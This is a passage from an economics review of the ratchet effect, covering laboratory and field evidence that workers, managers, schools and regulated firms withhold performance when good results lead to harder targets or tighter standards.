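A worker at the food stand gained 23.5 points per round, or about 24 euro cents, by hiding ability. Students in that experiment earned 14 euros on average, including 5 for showing up, and those who stuffed envelopes earned about $14. A worker at a real factory may be protecting years of earnings. The best evidence on whether the size of the stakes matters comes from the Chinese experiment, where paying students five times as much made them hide sooner but no more often in the end. Experiments with small stakes may therefore understate how quickly people learn to hide. This is one comparison in one game, though, and even the higher pay was small next to what a manager could lose from years of tougher plans.

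Using students as subjects seems to be a smaller problem than one might expect. Fréchette reviewed 13 experiments that compared students with people who had relevant work experience. In nine, both groups responded to the incentives in similar ways. Where they differed, the professionals were more often further from the theory's predictions, sometimes because they brought habits from work that did not fit the game. In one auction, seven of nine professional wool buyers did not notice that prices fell sharply during each session; in their trade, a lower price usually means poorer wool.

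The managers in the Chinese experiment withheld performance more often when the instructions described a situation like their own. An abstract game with students may therefore understate how well experienced people do this. But these managers had worked under planners who set targets from past output, so they were probably better at it than most.

Most of these games have only two periods. Charness and colleagues made the last stage twice as long as the first to give the future more weight, and they argue that the importance of the future should matter more than the number of periods. That is true of Weitzman's model but not of Bhaskar and Mailath's, in which each added period makes it more expensive to get a worker to try hard, an effect that a two-period game cannot test. Charness and colleagues expect, but have not proved, that workers in a longer game with a known end would hide their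 ability early on and reveal it later.

Participants in the food-stand game also met a new partner in every round, so a firm that charged one worker the high fee had no reason to worry about its reputation with the next. In *Turning the Ratchet*, that worry keeps a firm with many workers honest, so the experiment may overstate hiding in workplaces where people talk about how the employer treats them.

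Firms in the food-stand game could not pay for information, because Charness and colleagues fixed the first week's fee at 15 points so that able workers would face a real choice. The game therefore shows how agents respond to fixed first terms, but it cannot test what Freixas and colleagues or Laffont and Tirole predict about a principal's first offer.

The envelope experiment had no principal. The limit of 29 was public, and the pay cut was automatic. Cardella and Depew defend this design by pointing out that piece workers often worked out how much they could earn before managers cut the rate. That may be true in an old factory with settled customs, but workers in a new job have to guess both the limit and whether the employer will really cut the rate. The experiment cannot show how many would hold back output based on a guess.

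All of these experimenters chose payoffs that made hiding ability worthwhile. Their results are good evidence that many people will hide ability when they clearly gain from it, and that fewer will when competition or turnover removes the gain. The share of workers who hide ability in a game is a poor guide to how often real jobs give people the same incentive. There is some evidence of the behavior outside the laboratory. Cardella and Depew cite a field experiment in which tree planters planted less during a trial period when a low count could win them a higher piece rate.

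## Evidence from workplaces

The oldest workplace evidence is testimony. Stanley Mathewson, whose 1931 book contains the tire plant story, studied non-union workers, so no organization was telling them to limit output. Bojilov, Brahm and Poblete (2025), in *Measuring the Output Reduction due to Incentive Ratcheting in the Field*, summarize his conclusion that workers restricted output mainly because of the ratchet effect. The woman in his book who never worked at full capacity was sure that most restriction came from a worker's wish "to save and protect herself".

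In 1944 the sociologist Donald Roy took a job as a drill operator in an American machine shop, and for most of a year he recorded his output and earnings. His article *Quota Restriction and Goldbricking in a Machine Shop* (1952) reports that on jobs with generous piece rates, operators kept their earnings to an unofficial ceiling of about $1.25 an hour because they expected the company to retime any job that paid more. On jobs with poor rates, they gave up on the bonus, collected their guaranteed hourly pay and worked slowly. The ceiling is a clear case of the ratchet effect. The slow work on poorly paid jobs is harder to classify, since operators may have seen no point in hurrying or may have hoped that the company would raise the rate.

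Roy had an advantage over any manager because he knew how fast he could drill and how much of his shift he spent idle, but he knew this only about himself, in one shop.

Clawson, whom Cardella and Depew quote, wrote in 1980 that employers "always cut the price they paid workers". The usual counterexample is Lincoln Electric, an American maker of welding equipment known for changing a piece rate only when the method of doing the job changes. Carmichael and Macleod cite it, along with the English cotton-spinning industry of the nineteenth century, as an example of piece rates winning workers' cooperation. The case fits the theory, since workers who trust the rate have no reason to hide a faster method. But Lincoln is also known for large yearly bonuses and for avoiding layoffs, either of which could make people work hard, and nobody knows what the same workers would have done if managers had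 cut rates.

### Why the effect is hard to measure

Employers' records show targets and results, but rarely what workers could have produced. Many studies have found that targets rise after good results, but this is evidence only of the ratchet principle, not of workers withholding performance.

Suppose a travel agency beats its revenue target by 10 percent and head office raises the next target by 10 percent. The records look the same whatever caused the extra revenue, but the cause affects how hard the new target is to meet. If a rival across the street has closed, the extra customers will probably come back, and the new target will be no harder for the staff to meet than the old one. If the branch had a lucky year with one huge booking, the new target will be very hard to meet. If the staff worked through their lunch breaks, they will have to do so for another year to meet it.

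Proof that people are making less effort than they could would not show that a ratchet is the cause. Macartney (2015), in *The Dynamic Effects of Educational Accountability*, points out that a badly designed target can weaken effort year after year without any ratchet. If a target leaves out something beyond the workers' control, their effort matters less to whether they hit it. In models like Weitzman's, which have no end date, the ratchet also lowers effort by the same amount every year, so the two causes are indistinguishable.

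The more convincing studies therefore find a case in which the threat of a harder target changes while the work stays the same.

### Tree planters

Bellemare and Shearer (2014), in *Measuring Ratchet Effects within a Firm*, ran an experiment in a tree-planting company. Steep or rocky ground slows planters down, so the manager normally inspects each block of land, announces a rate per tree and keeps it until the block is finished.

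In June 2010 the manager broke this habit on two blocks. He told the planters that he had not had time to inspect the land, but that it looked similar to a block they had recently planted at 16 cents a tree, and that they would start at the same rate. If their average output over the first two or three days was lower than on the earlier block, he would raise the rate, including for trees already planted. In fact he had chosen the blocks because they were equally hard to plant. The planters did not know they were in an experiment.

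The table shows the average number of trees each planter planted per day. In both cases the manager raised the rate to 20 cents after the trial.

| | Earlier block, fixed rate | Trial period | After the raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short block (15 planters, 5 days planned) | 1,667 | 1,566 | 1,910 |
| Long block (8 planters, 10 days planned) | 1,821 | 1,246 | 1,650 |

After adjusting for weather, Bellemare and Shearer estimate the loss across both blocks at 19 percent. The evidence is strong for the long block, where output fell by 576 trees a day, or 32 percent, and adjusting for weather hardly changes that. They also report a loss of 39.6 percent for this block, calculated from a statistical baseline of 1,443 trees instead of the 1,821 that the planters averaged. The evidence from the short block is weaker, because output fell by only 6 percent, which could be chance, and the estimate rises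 to 15 percent only after a weather adjustment based on eight days of planting.

Planters on the long block had more days to enjoy a higher rate, so they had more to gain from going slowly. The result therefore supports Ickes and Samuelson's idea that moving workers between jobs weakens the ratchet effect. But the crews also differed in size, and eight people can agree on a slow pace more easily than fifteen. On the short block, the planters slowed down only on the second day, after they had a chance to talk.

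Planters earned slightly more by going slowly. Over the ten planned days, a planter on the long block who kept up the earlier pace at 16 cents per tree would have earned about $2,910. At the speeds in the table, with the raise applied to every tree, the same planter would have earned about $3,060. Returning to full speed after the raise would have brought in nearly $3,300, but the planters stayed 9 percent below their earlier pace even though the firm was now paying a quarter more per tree. Bellemare and Shearer suggest that they may have feared that a sudden jump would reveal they had been holding back, or that they were content with what they were already earning.

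These planters were trying to win a raise. In *Piece-rate cuts and ratchet effects* (2022), Shearer studied planters who, like the workers in the tire plant, were trying to avoid a cut. They started above the regular rate and were told that their rate would come down if they earned too much in the first few days. According to Bojilov and colleagues, they too reduced their effort by around 20 percent.

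### Salespeople in Chile

CCU, the largest drinks company in Chile, pays its salespeople partly according to their sales as a percentage of a monthly goal. A lower goal makes each sale worth more. One more case of beer adds 1 percentage point if the goal is 100 cases and 1.25 points if the goal is 80.

*Incentives and Ratcheting in a Multiproduct Firm* (Brahm and Poblete, 2018) reports an experiment in which 53 salespeople at one company had their sales goal raised for one type of product and lowered for another. Salespeople who did not expect their supervisor to raise goals after a good month sold more of the product with the lower goal, as the bonus encouraged them to do. Those who expected large increases sold less of it, probably because they would have beaten the lower goal easily and their supervisor would then have raised it.

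The average salesperson's sales did not change, because the changes in the two groups canceled out. A researcher who looked only at the average would have concluded that salespeople ignore their goals. The experiment shows that expectations about future goals affect what people sell. It does not show how much the company loses in total, because salespeople were shifting effort between products.

Bojilov and colleagues used a reorganization of the same company to estimate the total. Until August 2016, supervisors set the goals for about 320 salespeople in the large cities as they saw fit. When a salesperson beat a goal by 10 percent, the next goal rose by about 6 percent on average, but some supervisors raised goals much more than that and others hardly at all. CCU then set everyone's goals by a public formula. Salespeople whose supervisors had raised goals the most now faced less ratcheting,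 and those whose supervisors had raised them the least faced more.

If the ratchet had been holding sales back, the people with strict supervisors should have improved the most, and they did. Salespeople whose supervisors had been one standard deviation stricter, a typical difference, improved by 17 to 20 percent more after the switch. The change came within about a month, and it was as large among salespeople without higher education as among the rest. Bojilov and colleagues found no such pattern in the part of the sales force that had used the formula all along.

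This is good evidence that supervisors' habits affected sales, but the size of the effect is less certain. Before the switch, people with strict supervisors should already have been selling less than others. The estimates point that way but are too imprecise to rule out no difference. Bojilov and colleagues also compared four groups of salespeople, ranked by how strict their supervisors had been. In their main version, sales in the strictest group grew by a factor of about 2.4 relative to the most lenient group. Average sales rose by only 10 percent, or 20 percent after adjusting for season and location, so sales in the most lenient group would have had to fall by roughly a third, which is a lot for a change in how goals are set.

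They also estimate that removing the ratchet completely would raise sales by 34 to 39 percent, which they call an upper bound. However, nobody in the data worked without a ratchet after the switch. The formula sets each goal at 25 percent of last month's sales, 15 percent of the month before, 10 percent of the month before that and 50 percent of the same month a year earlier. An extra case sold today therefore adds a quarter of a case to next month's goal and a full case in total to goals over the next year. A strict supervisor would raise goals by the same total, but in less time.

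Salespeople understood how this worked. In a union document from 2017, the year after the switch, leaders described the company's goals as a "brake on sales", and one salesperson said, "I just meet the goals". Daily records from 2017 to 2019 show that sales fell as salespeople neared and passed their monthly goals. Sales were 12 percent lower once a salesperson had reached 90 percent of the goal than when they were below 80 percent, 18 percent lower just after they had met it, and 27 percent lower once they were more than 20 percent above it. Some of this slowdown might have happened without a ratchet, because the commission stops growing at 125 percent of the goal and customers who have just stocked up need less.

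Workers who don't understand their pay scheme may not hold back effort. In the field and laboratory experiments in *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision* (Abeler, Huffman and Raymond, 2023), complicated schemes led workers to make more effort than a fully rational worker would. Bojilov and colleagues note that the workers in the field experiment were new hires, while CCU's salespeople had had years to learn how goals were set. If experience explains the difference in results, a ratchet may do little harm in its first months and more later, so a short trial would make a new bonus scheme look better than it is.

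### Teachers and test scores

From the 1996–97 school year, North Carolina paid a bonus to the principal and all the teachers of a school if its pupils' test scores grew enough. To be fair to schools with weaker pupils, the state based the targets on the same pupils' scores a year earlier. If a class scored well in grade four, its grade-five teachers had a harder target.

In a pupil's last year at a school, however, a high score raises the target for the next school instead. A school that ends at grade five sends its pupils to a middle school, which has to improve on their scores, while a school that runs to grade eight has to do so itself for three more years. Macartney reasoned that if schools were holding back, the bonus scheme should have raised grade-five scores more in schools that ended at grade five than in those that ran to grade eight.

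Macartney compared scores from before and after the reform, adjusting for pupils' backgrounds and teachers' qualifications. Grade-five scores rose by 8.8 points in schools ending at grade five and by 7.3 points in schools ending at grade eight. Some of that 1.5-point gap could have had other causes, since most of the schools ending at grade eight were in rural areas, where families and jobs may have been changing differently. He therefore subtracted the corresponding gap in grade four, 0.5 points, which left 1 point, or 5.9 percent of the standard deviation of grade-five scores.

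With other adjustments, the figure is as low as 4.7 percent. Macartney cites estimates that teachers account for 8 to 15 percent of a standard deviation in test scores, so the effect is large by comparison. The figure probably understates the ratchet, because in theory schools ending at grade eight also hold back more in grade four, and the subtraction removes that part. It also measures only the difference between two kinds of school, both of which had some reason to hold back in the earlier grades.

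When Macartney looked only at schools that had kept the same grades throughout the period, the effect grew to between 1.4 and 1.7 points. A similar comparison with schools ending at grade six gave an effect of 3.9 to 5.6 percent of a standard deviation, but this became statistically indistinguishable from zero when he again included only schools that had kept the same grades. Only 36 of the schools ending at grade six had done so, so that test could easily have missed a real effect.

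Lower scores don't prove that teachers worked less hard, because a principal could also lower scores by moving the best teachers to the grade where high scores don't hurt the school later. Macartney found signs of this, but the effect was nearly as large among teachers who had stayed in the same grade, and he attributes more than half of the total to effort. The principal and the teachers may have held back in different ways, so studying only the teachers could miss part of the effect.

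Macartney suggests lowering the weight of last year's score in the target until the target grows no faster than scores do. Good teaching would then no longer be penalized later. But this year's target would also be easier to reach, which could weaken the current incentive.

### Farm tenants and travel agents

A tenant who expects the landowner to raise the rent after a good harvest has a reason to farm less well. Allen and Lueck (1999), in *Searching for Ratchet Effects in Agricultural Contracts*, looked for this effect in contracts from the Great Plains of the United States, where some tenants paid rent in cash and others paid with a share of the crop. They found limited evidence of a ratchet in the share contracts and no evidence that it affected the choice between cash and share contracts.

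The ratchet effect may be unimportant in modern farming, and Bojilov and colleagues suggest that competition may explain why. A tenant who can rent from a neighbor has little to fear from one landowner who demands too much. CCU's salespeople, by contrast, worked for the country's main drinks company, and those with permanent contracts almost never left. This contrast fits the laboratory finding that workers stopped holding back when two firms competed for them.

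Cardella and Depew suggest that the result may instead come from an assumption Allen and Lueck had to make, that the matching of landowners with new and existing tenants was unrelated to anything else that affects the contract. If landowners keep their best tenants and replace the others, comparing old and new tenants is a poor way to detect the ratchet effect. The study is therefore weak evidence for or against the effect.

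In *Ratcheting Effect and the Role of Relative Target Setting*, Aranda, Arellano and Davila (2013) studied how targets were set, using five years of data on 376 branches of a large travel company. When setting a branch's target, supervisors considered the results of similar branches as well as the branch's own. One manager told them that "to talk about targets is to talk mainly about justice", meaning that people with the same work and resources should face the same demands.

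A branch whose target had been low relative to its peers' results got a bigger increase the next year. When a branch beat an already demanding target, supervisors raised the target by less. They seem to have attributed the good result to unusual effort, which might not last, and to have been reluctant to punish it.

IESE, the business school where Davila works, presented the study in *The Tao of target setting* (2015) as showing that targets work best when they take account of peers, which goes further than the evidence. The study shows how supervisors set targets, but it is poor evidence of whether staff held back less as a result. *Relative Performance Evaluation and the Ratchet Effect* (Casas-Arce, Holzhacker and colleagues, 2018) gives the claim more support, with a model in which using peers' past results reduces the ratchet effect and data on targets in 354 units of a government agency.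 However, Meyer and Vickers showed that such comparisons can make the ratchet effect worse if the units have only luck in common.

### Senior managers

Matějka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2024) argue in *The Ratchet Effect: Theory and Empirical Evidence* that the tests in earlier field studies can detect a ratchet effect where there is none, and they propose a different test.

Suppose a manager runs a division with a profit target of 100 and expects just to meet it. The division wins some loyal new customers, earns 110 and can expect to earn 110 again next year. Head office raises the target to 106. This counts as a ratchet in a test based on targets, since the target rose by 60 percent of the overshoot. But the manager now expects to beat the target by 4 with no extra work, so good performance has made the manager's job easier.

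If the division had earned 110 because the manager gave up every weekend, the same target of 106 would be harder than the old one, because without the weekends the division would earn 100 again. Matějka and his colleagues therefore ask whether managers find their targets more difficult after good performance. That would be a sign of the ratchet effect, whereas a higher target alone would not.

Matějka and his colleagues tested for the ratchet effect in nine annual surveys of high-level managers and executives, from 2011 to 2019. Like earlier researchers, they found strong evidence that companies raised targets after good performance. But managers who had performed well tended to find their next targets easier, so the researchers rejected the ratchet effect for the managers and executives surveyed.

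The pattern was stronger where successful managers knew more than their superiors about future performance, and where long-term commitments were more credible. Both results fit the theory. A company that relies on what its managers know may have to leave them an information rent, and an easy target can provide one. Managers who believe that the company will keep providing it have less reason to hide anything. The model assumes that a company cannot promise a particular target years ahead but can commit to a way of turning results into targets. The regulator in Laffont and Tirole's model has less power to commit than this, and would need more to avoid the ratchet effect.

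Trust may partly substitute for a formal commitment not to raise targets. Strategic Finance's *Reversing the ratchet effect* describes research by Jasmijn Bol and Jeremy Lill, in which trust kept employees working hard after they had met their targets.

Even if targets get easier after good results, as the survey suggests, managers may still gain by hiding part of those results. Suppose the manager with the loyal customers had pushed 5 of the profit into the following year and reported 105. Under the same rule, the next target would be 103 instead of 106, and the manager could expect to beat it by 7, even before counting the 5 held over. If the managers who did better in the survey mostly had lasting advantages, such as a growing market, their targets would seem easier even if extra effort on its own made targets harder. Managers who have just had a good year may also feel more confident,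 and confident people find targets easier.

The criticism applies mainly to studies that infer a ratchet effect from rising targets. Bellemare and Shearer, Macartney, and Bojilov and colleagues all looked at output, so their findings hold despite it. Differences between executives and planters, salespeople and teachers could also explain the different results. Executives can often negotiate their targets in person, and the chance that a good year will lead to a better job elsewhere may outweigh the ratchet. CCU set its salespeople's goals by formula, and few of the salespeople ever left the company.

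## Evidence from regulated industries

When a regulated company performs well, the regulator may use the result to set a legal limit on the company's prices or a standard for its whole industry, whereas a salesperson's good month raises only that salesperson's goal.

### Price controls

Most water, gas and electricity networks have no direct rivals, so a regulator limits what they charge. It can set prices to cover whatever the company spends plus a fair profit. Oxera's *Encouraging efficiency in regulated sectors* explains that prices then change whenever costs change. A company that saves £1 million has to cut customers' bills by £1 million, so it gains nothing.

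The economist Stephen Littlechild (2024) recalls proposing an alternative for British Telecommunications in 1983 and for the water industry in 1986. Under this scheme, the regulator lets prices rise each year by inflation, measured by the retail prices index (RPI), minus a number called X. If inflation is 4 percent and X is 3, prices may rise by 1 percent, whatever happens to the company's costs. According to Frontier Economics' *Out of step?*, the company keeps all the profit from savings beyond X until the control period ends. The regulator then resets prices using what the savings revealed, but lets the company keep its past profits.

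Most British price controls last five years, according to a report by the consultancy CEPA (2009) for the energy regulator Ofgem. Regulators usually take the latest year of audited costs as a base year and project costs forward from it, with an allowance for future efficiency.

This is the ratchet principle with a delay. Suppose a company finds a way to save £1 million a year forever and starts on the first day of a five-year period. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the savings it keeps during those five years are worth about 22 percent of the whole. Under Weitzman's formula, a manager whose target rose by the full overshoot every year would keep only 5 percent.

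### Why savings come early

A company gains less from the same saving if it makes it later in the period, because the next review is closer. Oxera (2018) therefore expects savings to come in steps, with a burst early in each period.

The regulator needs audited costs in time for its review, so the base year, whose costs it uses to set the next prices, might be year 4 of 5. If a saving starts in year 5, the regulator doesn't see it when setting those prices, and the company keeps it for that year and the five that follow. Oxera thinks the incentive to cut costs was probably strongest in the year after the base year. The table shows how long a company would keep a permanent saving under a simple reset and under a rolling scheme.

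| Year in which the saving starts | Years kept, simple reset | Years kept, rolling scheme |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 (base year) | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 6 | 5 |

A manager who finds a way to save £1 million a year in year 4 earns the company £2 million by acting at once and £6 million by waiting a year. Extra spending in the base year could also pay off if the regulator mistook it for normal spending and allowed for it in each of the next five years.

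Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales, partly corrected for this in its 1999 review and introduced a rolling scheme. Under this scheme, a company that starts saving £1 million a year in year 4 keeps the money in years 4 and 5, and the regulator adds £1 million to its allowance in each of years 6, 7 and 8. The company then has no reason to delay the saving. It still loses the saving after five years, so the ratchet remains.

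The evidence that companies delayed savings is weaker than the theoretical argument that they would. A burst of savings after a review could also come from investors pressing managers to beat a new target. The commentary *Price Controls* describes companies that protest before a review that the targets are impossible, then often beat them. The regulator responds with a deeper cut, and the companies find more savings. If companies had been frank and regulators' forecasts unbiased, the targets should have proved too hard about as often as too easy. But the companies may not have known what they could save until they had a reason to look, and the system was designed to give them one.

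Ofgem also said in a 2019 statement, quoted by Jamasb (2020), that when returns across a whole sector fall well outside expectations, the likelier causes are forecasting errors, a badly calibrated price control or companies exploiting their better information. Only the last of these involves companies hiding anything.

### Longer periods and smaller shares

A longer price control lets a company keep more of what it saves. Ofgem (2010) considered longer controls because network companies were about to make large investments whose costs would last for decades. At a discount rate of 5 percent, extending a control from five to ten years would raise the company's share of a permanent saving made on the first day from 22 to 39 percent.

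But the promise has to be believable. Reckon's *Longer-term price controls* (2009), a paper for the same review, warned that forecasts get worse over ten years, so companies might run short of money or collect windfall profits, which might lead the regulator to reopen the control early. Ofgem set eight-year controls from 2013 and later returned to five-year ones. The current control for gas networks and electricity transmission runs from April 2026 to March 2031, according to Ofgem's *RIIO-3 Final Determinations Overview Document* (2025).

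Ofgem also makes companies share savings with customers as they arise. According to Oxera (2025), the company's share is 39 percent in gas transmission and 50 percent in gas distribution. A gas distributor that makes a permanent saving on the first day therefore keeps about 11 percent of the saving's value. A small share weakens the incentive to save, but it also makes an inflated forecast less profitable. A company that persuades the regulator it needs £10 million more than it does keeps £5 million at a 50 percent share and £3.9 million at 39 percent.

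Regulators have tried to get honest forecasts by offering a menu, in which a company that forecasts lower spending keeps more of any saving. Oxera's *Assessing approaches to expenditure and incentives* (2018) describes how Ofwat considered a menu for its 2009 review to give companies a reason to reveal what they needed to spend. Ofgem ran a similar scheme, the Information Quality Incentive, which Jamasb expected to be replaced by a reward for good business plans. Like the Soviet counterplan, a menu stops working if companies expect their forecasts to count against them at the next review.

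Some proposals would strengthen the ratchet effect. Frontier Economics discusses one in which regulators would use a database of past outperformance to set the returns they allow in the next period. If the database covered a whole sector, each company's own savings would barely affect its future return, as with the worker whose output is averaged with that of nine others on identical machines. If regulators used each company's own record instead, the incentive to hold back would be much stronger.

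For the previous set of controls, Ofgem raised the yearly efficiency target by 0.2 percentage points as an "innovation uplift". Network companies appealed to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which struck out the increase. Such an increase takes money from the companies but does little to discourage innovation, because the target is the same whether or not a company innovates.

### Standards that follow the technology

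Regulators of pollution and product safety often base a standard on what companies have shown they can achieve. In the 1960s California would not require pollution controls on cars until a minimum number of developers had demonstrated devices that worked at a reasonable cost. A carmaker that didn't want the requirement therefore had a reason not to demonstrate a working device.

Companies can also gain from a tighter standard. Suppose A and B are the only makers of refrigerators. The price is $1,000 minus $1 for each refrigerator the two companies sell in a week, and each refrigerator costs $400 to make. If each company chooses its best output given the other's, each makes 200 a week, the price is $600 and each earns a weekly profit of $40,000.

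Either company could develop a cheap way to save energy. If one does, the regulator will see that a tighter standard is affordable and impose it on both. Meeting that standard adds $30 to the cost of a refrigerator made with the new method and $120 to the cost of one made without it.

| | A's cost | B's cost | A's weekly profit | B's weekly profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither develops the method | $400 | $400 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
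| Only A develops it | $430 | $520 | $48,400 | $16,900 |
| Both develop it, or B copies A | $430 | $430 | $36,100 | $36,100 |

If B can't copy the method, A gains $8,400 a week from the tighter standard, even though its own costs rise, because B's costs rise more. If B can copy it, A loses $3,900 and would have been better off without the method. A company with no rivals always loses from a tighter standard. If A had the market to itself, for example, its profit would fall from $90,000 to $81,225.

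In a market like this with two companies, the innovator gains only if the standard raises its rival's cost by more than twice as much as its own. The threshold falls as the number of rivals grows. With nine rivals that all lack the method, the standard needs to raise each rival's cost by only about 11 percent more than it raises the innovator's.

Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, describes two forces, the ratchet effect and the effect of raising rivals' costs. In his model, a regulator announces a standard, companies invest in cheaper ways to meet it, and the regulator then revises the standard based on what they achieved. He compares this with a regulator that can commit to its first standard.

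In Puller's numerical example, a monopolist doesn't innovate at all when the regulator can't commit to its future policy, and the regulator achieves 83 percent of the possible welfare gain, compared with 98 percent with commitment. With two companies, the regulator achieves 99 percent even without commitment, because each company innovates to keep the other from getting ahead. This result depends on patents or secrecy to limit how much each company benefits from the other's innovations. When four fifths of one company's progress passes to the other, neither invests in innovation.

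If one company's compliance costs are only modestly higher than the other's, the regulator keeps the standard down to preserve competition, and the lower-cost company has almost no reason to innovate further. If the gap is large, the lower-cost company invests heavily to bring about a standard that drives its rival out of the market. Within part of that range, companies innovate more when the regulator cannot commit than when it can. Puller warns that the results are sensitive to the numbers and functional forms he chose, so they show what can happen but not how often it does.

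Nobody in this model has private information. The monopolist declines to invent a clean technology rather than concealing one from the regulator. An agent that can refuse to create a capability therefore doesn't need to know anything the principal doesn't, so this case requires less than the first of the four conditions for the ratchet effect.

Yao (1988), in *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control*, studied an industry that chooses its research jointly, facing a regulator that cannot commit and doesn't know how much the industry could achieve. According to Puller's summary, the industry invests too little. The refrigerator example shows why joint choice matters. If the research costs less than $8,400 a week, each company does better by developing the method, whatever the other does. But their combined profit is highest, at $80,000, when neither develops it, so they would agree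 not to develop it if they could make a binding agreement.

Regulators often consider how many companies could meet a stricter standard before adopting it. *Considering how many firms can meet pollutant standards can spur green tech* (2020) describes a model in which a stricter standard becomes more likely as the proportion of companies able to meet it rises. In the model, this approach can encourage green technology more effectively than a rule that ignores the proportion.

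Pollution taxes reverse the usual incentive to withhold performance. When cleaning up gets cheaper, the best tax on each remaining ton of pollution falls, so a company that innovates can expect a lower tax. Its rivals pay the lower tax too, which is a drawback for the innovator.

### Agreements among rivals

The best-documented cases of withheld technology involve companies acting together. Carmakers told California in the 1960s that they could not fit exhaust controls before their 1967 models. In 1964 the state approved devices made by outside suppliers, which triggered the requirement, and the carmakers then fitted the controls to their 1966 models. The US Justice Department sued them in 1969 for conspiring to hold back pollution controls. The case ended in a consent decree, a court-approved settlement, so no judge ruled on the charge.

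The decree barred the companies from sharing research on emissions controls. Vinsel writes in *Establishing the State of the Art* that this left the government without information just as it needed to know what the companies could do. The Clean Air Act amendments of 1970 required drastic cuts in emissions but let the head of the Environmental Protection Agency suspend the standards for a year if carmakers could not meet them. The agency held hearings on the question between 1972 and 1975. A company that seemed unable to comply stood to gain a delay, and Puller cites analysts who say the companies held up the standards for several years by dragging their feet. They may be right, but it is hard to distinguish deliberate delay from difficulty with a hard engineering problem.

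In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. All three companies admitted taking part, and Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the agreement. It covered matters such as the size of the tanks for cleaning fluid, so the companies may have wanted to save money and space in the car more than to keep future standards low.

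### Companies acting alone

Clear cases of a company hiding a clean technology to avoid a tighter rule are hard to find. Advocates of electric vehicles accused carmakers of suppressing fuel cells for this reason, and California several times rolled back the zero-emission requirements it adopted in 1990 because few vehicles that met them were commercially feasible. Neither the accusation nor the rollbacks prove that any company withheld a workable car.

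Puller describes how Whirlpool invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for tougher energy standards. An executive at its competitor Maytag complained that Whirlpool thought it could use regulation "to their competitive advantage". In 1998 the US Department of Energy worried that a standard set at the level of the more efficient company might harm competition, the concern that restrains the regulator in Puller's model.

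DuPont spent more than $400 million on substitutes for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. It supported the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limited CFCs, and announced that it would start phasing them out a year early. Smaller producers were far behind in developing substitutes. The strategy fits the theory, but DuPont also had reason to fear for its reputation, and a producer with a declining product might have invested in replacements anyway.

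In June 1991 the oil company Unocal gave California's air regulator research showing that refiners could reduce emissions fairly cheaply by changing their gasoline, but it did not mention that it had applied for a patent. The regulator adopted a standard that overlapped with the patent, and courts later let Unocal collect 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners that infringed it. Unocal revealed its technical ability, the reverse of what the ratchet effect predicts, because it expected the tighter standard to cost its rivals more.

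Companies may even supply evidence against their own products. *For Safety or Profit?* (2019), a study of health and safety standards, finds that under certain conditions companies seek stricter limits on what they sell, and that they get them by choosing what scientific information to provide.

### Doing more than the law requires

Companies often cut pollution before the law requires it. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett argued in 2000 that some do so to prevent regulation, since voters and campaigners have less reason to demand a law when pollution is already falling. They found that releases of toxic chemicals fell more where membership in conservation groups, their measure of the threat of regulation, was higher. Companies in those places may also have wanted to please customers and neighbors, so the finding at most suggests a motive.

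If companies improve their performance voluntarily to head off regulation, good results lead to a weaker rule, which is the opposite of the ratchet effect. A company therefore has reason to show its improvements when they might prevent a rule, and to withhold them when a rule is coming anyway and the regulator will set its level by what companies can do.

In *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation*, Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2005) found that regulation and the expectation of it did more than public research spending to stimulate invention in sulfur dioxide controls for power plants. This counts against a general claim that companies hold back when they expect tighter rules. But specialist suppliers make much of this equipment, and they gain customers when a standard tightens. The power companies, which have to pay for it, may still have preferred to wait.

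Puller wrote in 2006 that researchers still needed to test his model. A good test would compare companies whose innovations can influence the standard with companies that must take the standard as given, but such pairs are hard to find.

### Protecting safety repairs

*Rule 407* of the US Federal Rules of Evidence is meant to keep improvements from counting against the people who make them. If a tenant falls on a steep staircase and the landlord then adds a landing, the tenant cannot use the landing to prove that the landlord was negligent. The advisory committee gave two reasons for the rule. The first is that a repair does not prove earlier fault. As an English judge put it in 1869, it is wrong to conclude that "because the world gets wiser as it gets older, therefore it was foolish before". The second, which the committee thought stronger, is that courts should encourage people to make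 things safer, or at least not discourage them.

In the terms of the theory, the court commits itself not to use certain information against the agent. The commitment covers only measures taken after the injury. A lawyer can still use the repair to show who controlled the staircase, or that a safer design was feasible, if the landlord disputes it. In a 1961 case over a plane crash, a court admitted evidence that Boeing had later changed the design of an alternator shaft, because it showed that a change was possible. The rule also does not stop regulators from basing a new standard on the improved design.

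Courts disagreed for years about whether the rule covered defective products as well as negligence, until a 1997 amendment settled the question in federal courts. States still differ. *Subsequent Remedial Measures 2000 and Beyond* (Carver, 2000) found four kinds of state rule, including Rhode Island's, which lets juries hear about later repairs in both kinds of case. According to *§ 13.07 Strict Liability Cases*, California's supreme court reasoned in 1974 that a large manufacturer would make the repair anyway because of concern for its public image and the cost of future lawsuits.

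That reasoning is plausible for a car company but less so for a homeowner deciding whether to install a barrier on an icy roof. Harvard's *The Exploding Pinto*, a set of teaching problems on evidence law, notes that homeowners may not know the rule exists. In *Who Knew?*, Boyko and Vacca consider defendants who made a repair without knowing that anyone had been hurt, and so had less reason to fear that the repair would be used against them in court.

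The rule also rests on the assumption that juries hold repairs against defendants. In *How Evidence of Subsequent Remedial Measures Matters*, Chao (2019) and a student, Kylie Santos, tested this on more than 1,700 mock jurors. Each watched a video of either the case about the tenant's fall on the stairs or a snowboarder's suit against the maker of the board. Some versions included evidence that the defendant had later made the staircase or snowboard safer. In both cases, the injured person won more often when jurors saw this evidence. In the staircase case, the effect shrank but did not disappear when a judge told jurors to use the evidence only for a permitted purpose and explained why.

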